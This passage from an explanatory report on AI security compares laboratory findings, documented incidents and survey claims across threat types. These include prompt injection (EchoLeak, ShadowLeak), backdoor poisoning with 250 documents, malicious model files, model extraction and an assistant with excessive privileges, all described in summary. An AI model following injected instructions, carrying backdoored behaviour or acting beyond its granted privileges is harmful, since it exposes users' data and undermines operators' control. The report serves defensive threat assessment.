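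Sophos, another security company, found that entirely new types of attack remain rare, which fits Shifat and colleagues' finding that flaws in language-model software are mostly familiar programming errors. Sophos's finding is a little more credible because security companies seldom benefit from playing down a new threat, although Sophos also sells protection against old ones. Rare attacks can still be important. EchoLeak, for example, combined a new kind of attack with an old weakness, the automatic loading of images.

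### The evidence side by side

The table compares the three kinds of evidence. OWASP's vote appears with the surveys because it also measures what practitioners think. IBM's and HiddenLayer's totals could include several of these categories, depending on what respondents noticed and how they classified it.

| Category | Laboratory evidence | Documented incidents | Survey claims |
|---|---|---|---|
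| Prompt injection | Strong. Success ranges from 0.1% of single attempts on the most resistant models to over half after many attempts on others | EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, with no known victims; 18 of Shifat and colleagues' 100 advisories; outside OWASP's top ten by incidents | First in OWASP's vote; could count towards IBM's 21% |
| Excessive agency | Little separate evidence, because tests of assistants with tools mostly measure prompt injection | 20 of the 100 advisories; the Supabase assistant had far broader privileges than it needed | OWASP's voters and incident record both moved it up |
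| Data poisoning and backdoors | Strong for simple behaviours. 250 documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion weights | Tay and Gmail's spam filter, both older systems; no confirmed case in a commercial language model | Could count towards IBM's 21%, if anyone noticed |
| Malicious model files | Strong. Some file formats run code as soon as someone loads them | Many, including the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face | Could count towards HiddenLayer's 77% |
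| Extraction of memorised text | Strong for famous books and repeated fine-tuning data, weak for details that appeared once in pretraining | OWASP's known example is an experiment; no published breakdown of disclosure incidents | Respondents may report it as inversion |
| Membership inference | Close to guessing on pretraining text, but very accurate on some document stores | None among the cases described above | Respondents may report it as inversion |
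| Model inversion | Researchers reconstructed blurred faces from a classifier in 2015 | None among the cases described above | IBM's average cost of $6.07 million, with doubtful labelling |
| Model extraction | Microsoft's testers copied an internal model through queries | US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation | Could count towards IBM's 21% |
| Leaks from logs, stores and hidden context | Not needed for most cases, which are ordinary software failures | Many, including ChatGPT's cache, DeepSeek and 302.ai | Could count towards HiddenLayer's 77% |
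| Misinformation | Models trained on poisoned medical text gave more harmful answers | Near the top of OWASP's incident record, but none of the 100 advisories | Near the bottom of OWASP's vote |
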